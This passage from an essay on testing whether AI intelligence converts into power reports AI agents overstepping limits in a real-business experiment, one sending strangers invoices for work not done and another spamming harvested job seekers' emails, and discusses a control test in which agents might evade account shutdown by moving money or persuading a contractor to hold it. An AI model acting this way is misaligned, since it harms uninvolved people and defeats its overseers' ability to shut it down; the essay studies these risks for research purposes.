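The top two results favor skeptics and the bottom one favors proponents. An unfavorable result weakens proponents' case less than it would weaken skeptics', because proponents can fairly say that the decisive gains may come at levels of ability the test did not reach. If they thought the newest model had already passed those levels, they would have to put a lower number in the top row.

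Skeptics might give the bottom result a ratio of 2 and proponents a ratio of 6, but the test would still work because both sides would agree on the direction and on a minimum of 2. If they could not agree even on the direction, they would learn before spending any money that they disagreed about something else, such as who has the white pieces.

A single test would not end the dispute. After a result with a ratio of 4, a skeptic who started at 10 percent would be at 31 percent, and a proponent who started at 90 percent would be at 97 percent. One reason not to expect more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, is that people who could greatly reduce a large disagreement with one question would probably disagree less already. The institute also suggests looking for "red and green flags", events that one side thinks unlikely but that would change its mind a great deal. The bottom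 row of the table would be a red flag for a skeptic.

### Small markets, well-equipped rivals and luck

The most serious practical objection is that the market may be too small, as Kalshi was for the AI system that made $2 million there. If the newest model filled its market in the first month, its results would level off for a reason unrelated to intelligence. It would help to keep budgets small, let each model choose its business, and measure how fast each business grew before it ran out of customers. Researchers should probably exclude financial trading, even though it is a much larger market. Alexander calls finance well contained and full of data, and suspects that AI has a special advantage there, so skeptics could reasonably call it partly a closed world.

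The agent's rivals will also have AI. If they all used the same model as the agent, its advantage might disappear however large the returns to intelligence were. In a small example from Project Deal, the stronger model sold items for an average of $24.18 when the buyer had the weaker model, but for only $18.63 when both sides had the stronger one. Skeptics would say the world will work this way, since people will have their own AI systems to defend them. Proponents worry most about a system well ahead of everyone else's. Researchers could accommodate both sides by running some businesses in markets where rivals used the newest model and others in markets where they did not, with separate likelihoods for each kind of market.

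Luck is a problem too. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong let AI models trade in live currency markets. Qwen gained 9.9 percent and DeepSeek lost 15.1 percent, and the models' trading ranking did not fully match their ranking on the university's reasoning tests. Reasoning may be of little use in trading, or one account per model may be too few to tell skill from luck. Fifty businesses per model would be better, but not as good as fifty independent trials, because copies of a model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

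An open test can also hurt people who never agreed to take part. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but if anyone had paid one before then, a careless scorer would have counted the payment as revenue. The agents also used about $2,800 of AI services and spent only $360 on anything else, so scorers have to subtract computing costs from profits.

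Rules against fraud and spam are therefore necessary, but they give proponents a new reason to discount the results, because the AI system they fear would not follow the rules. A simulation would let researchers remove the rules safely. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine business for a year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. But a simulated supplier can cheat only in ways that a programmer wrote or another model generated, so skeptics could again object to the setting. No single test can fully answer both objections, but a real market with rules and a simulated one without them would at least have different weaknesses.

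Skeptics could still object that money in an account the owner can close is not power. Grace's point about AI systems doing brilliant work while their owners keep the proceeds would apply to every business in the test. Even a spectacular result would show only that intelligence can get resources when people let it keep them, which is just part of what proponents claim.

### Evidence that comes too late

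An AI system that met every requirement would be far more capable than any person, act without supervision among people who opposed it, and gain real power over them. That would convince nearly everyone, but it is also what proponents want to prevent. Tests therefore become more dangerous as they get closer to what skeptics can fairly demand.

The two sides' habits of mind make this worse. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the skeptics in its 2023 study were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments for AI risk, but would change their views in response to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. That policy is sensible for most subjects, but it fails if the first clear demonstration is also the disaster, which could happen if power rises suddenly past some threshold of intelligence. Below that threshold, AI systems would look much the same whether returns were high or low,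 so no observation of them would be strong evidence for either.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that people may not know whether AGI has been built, even afterward. If so, proponents or skeptics who plan to reconsider their views once AGI arrives have no clear date for doing so.

AI systems also keep improving while researchers wait for results. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, then by the time researchers publish what a model did with its $10,000 in a one-year market test, companies might be selling agents that can handle tasks about ten times as long.

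These are reasons to prefer many modest tests to a single decisive one. A test whose result could move someone from 10 to 50 percent may be impossible to run safely, but four independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would move the same person to 64 percent. Tests of different kinds, such as a market, a negotiation and a long campaign of persuasion, would be closer to independent than four rounds of the same test.

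If power depends on a sudden threshold, the modest tests will miss it. Proponents who believe in such a threshold should say so when they write down their likelihoods, which would mean conceding that early tests can't support their view either. Skeptics would have to decide what precautions to accept without the demonstration they want.

The skeptics' claim about control is easier to test early. Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping AI systems under control without first aligning their goals is possible and doesn't look particularly hard. Researchers could check this in the market test by withdrawing an agent's access to its accounts without warning, while the business was still worth only a few thousand dollars. If successive models got better at keeping control of the money, for instance by moving it beforehand or persuading a contractor to hold it, skeptics would have the demonstration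 they ask for while little money was at stake. If every model immediately lost control, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, at least for businesses small enough to shut down without anyone else objecting.
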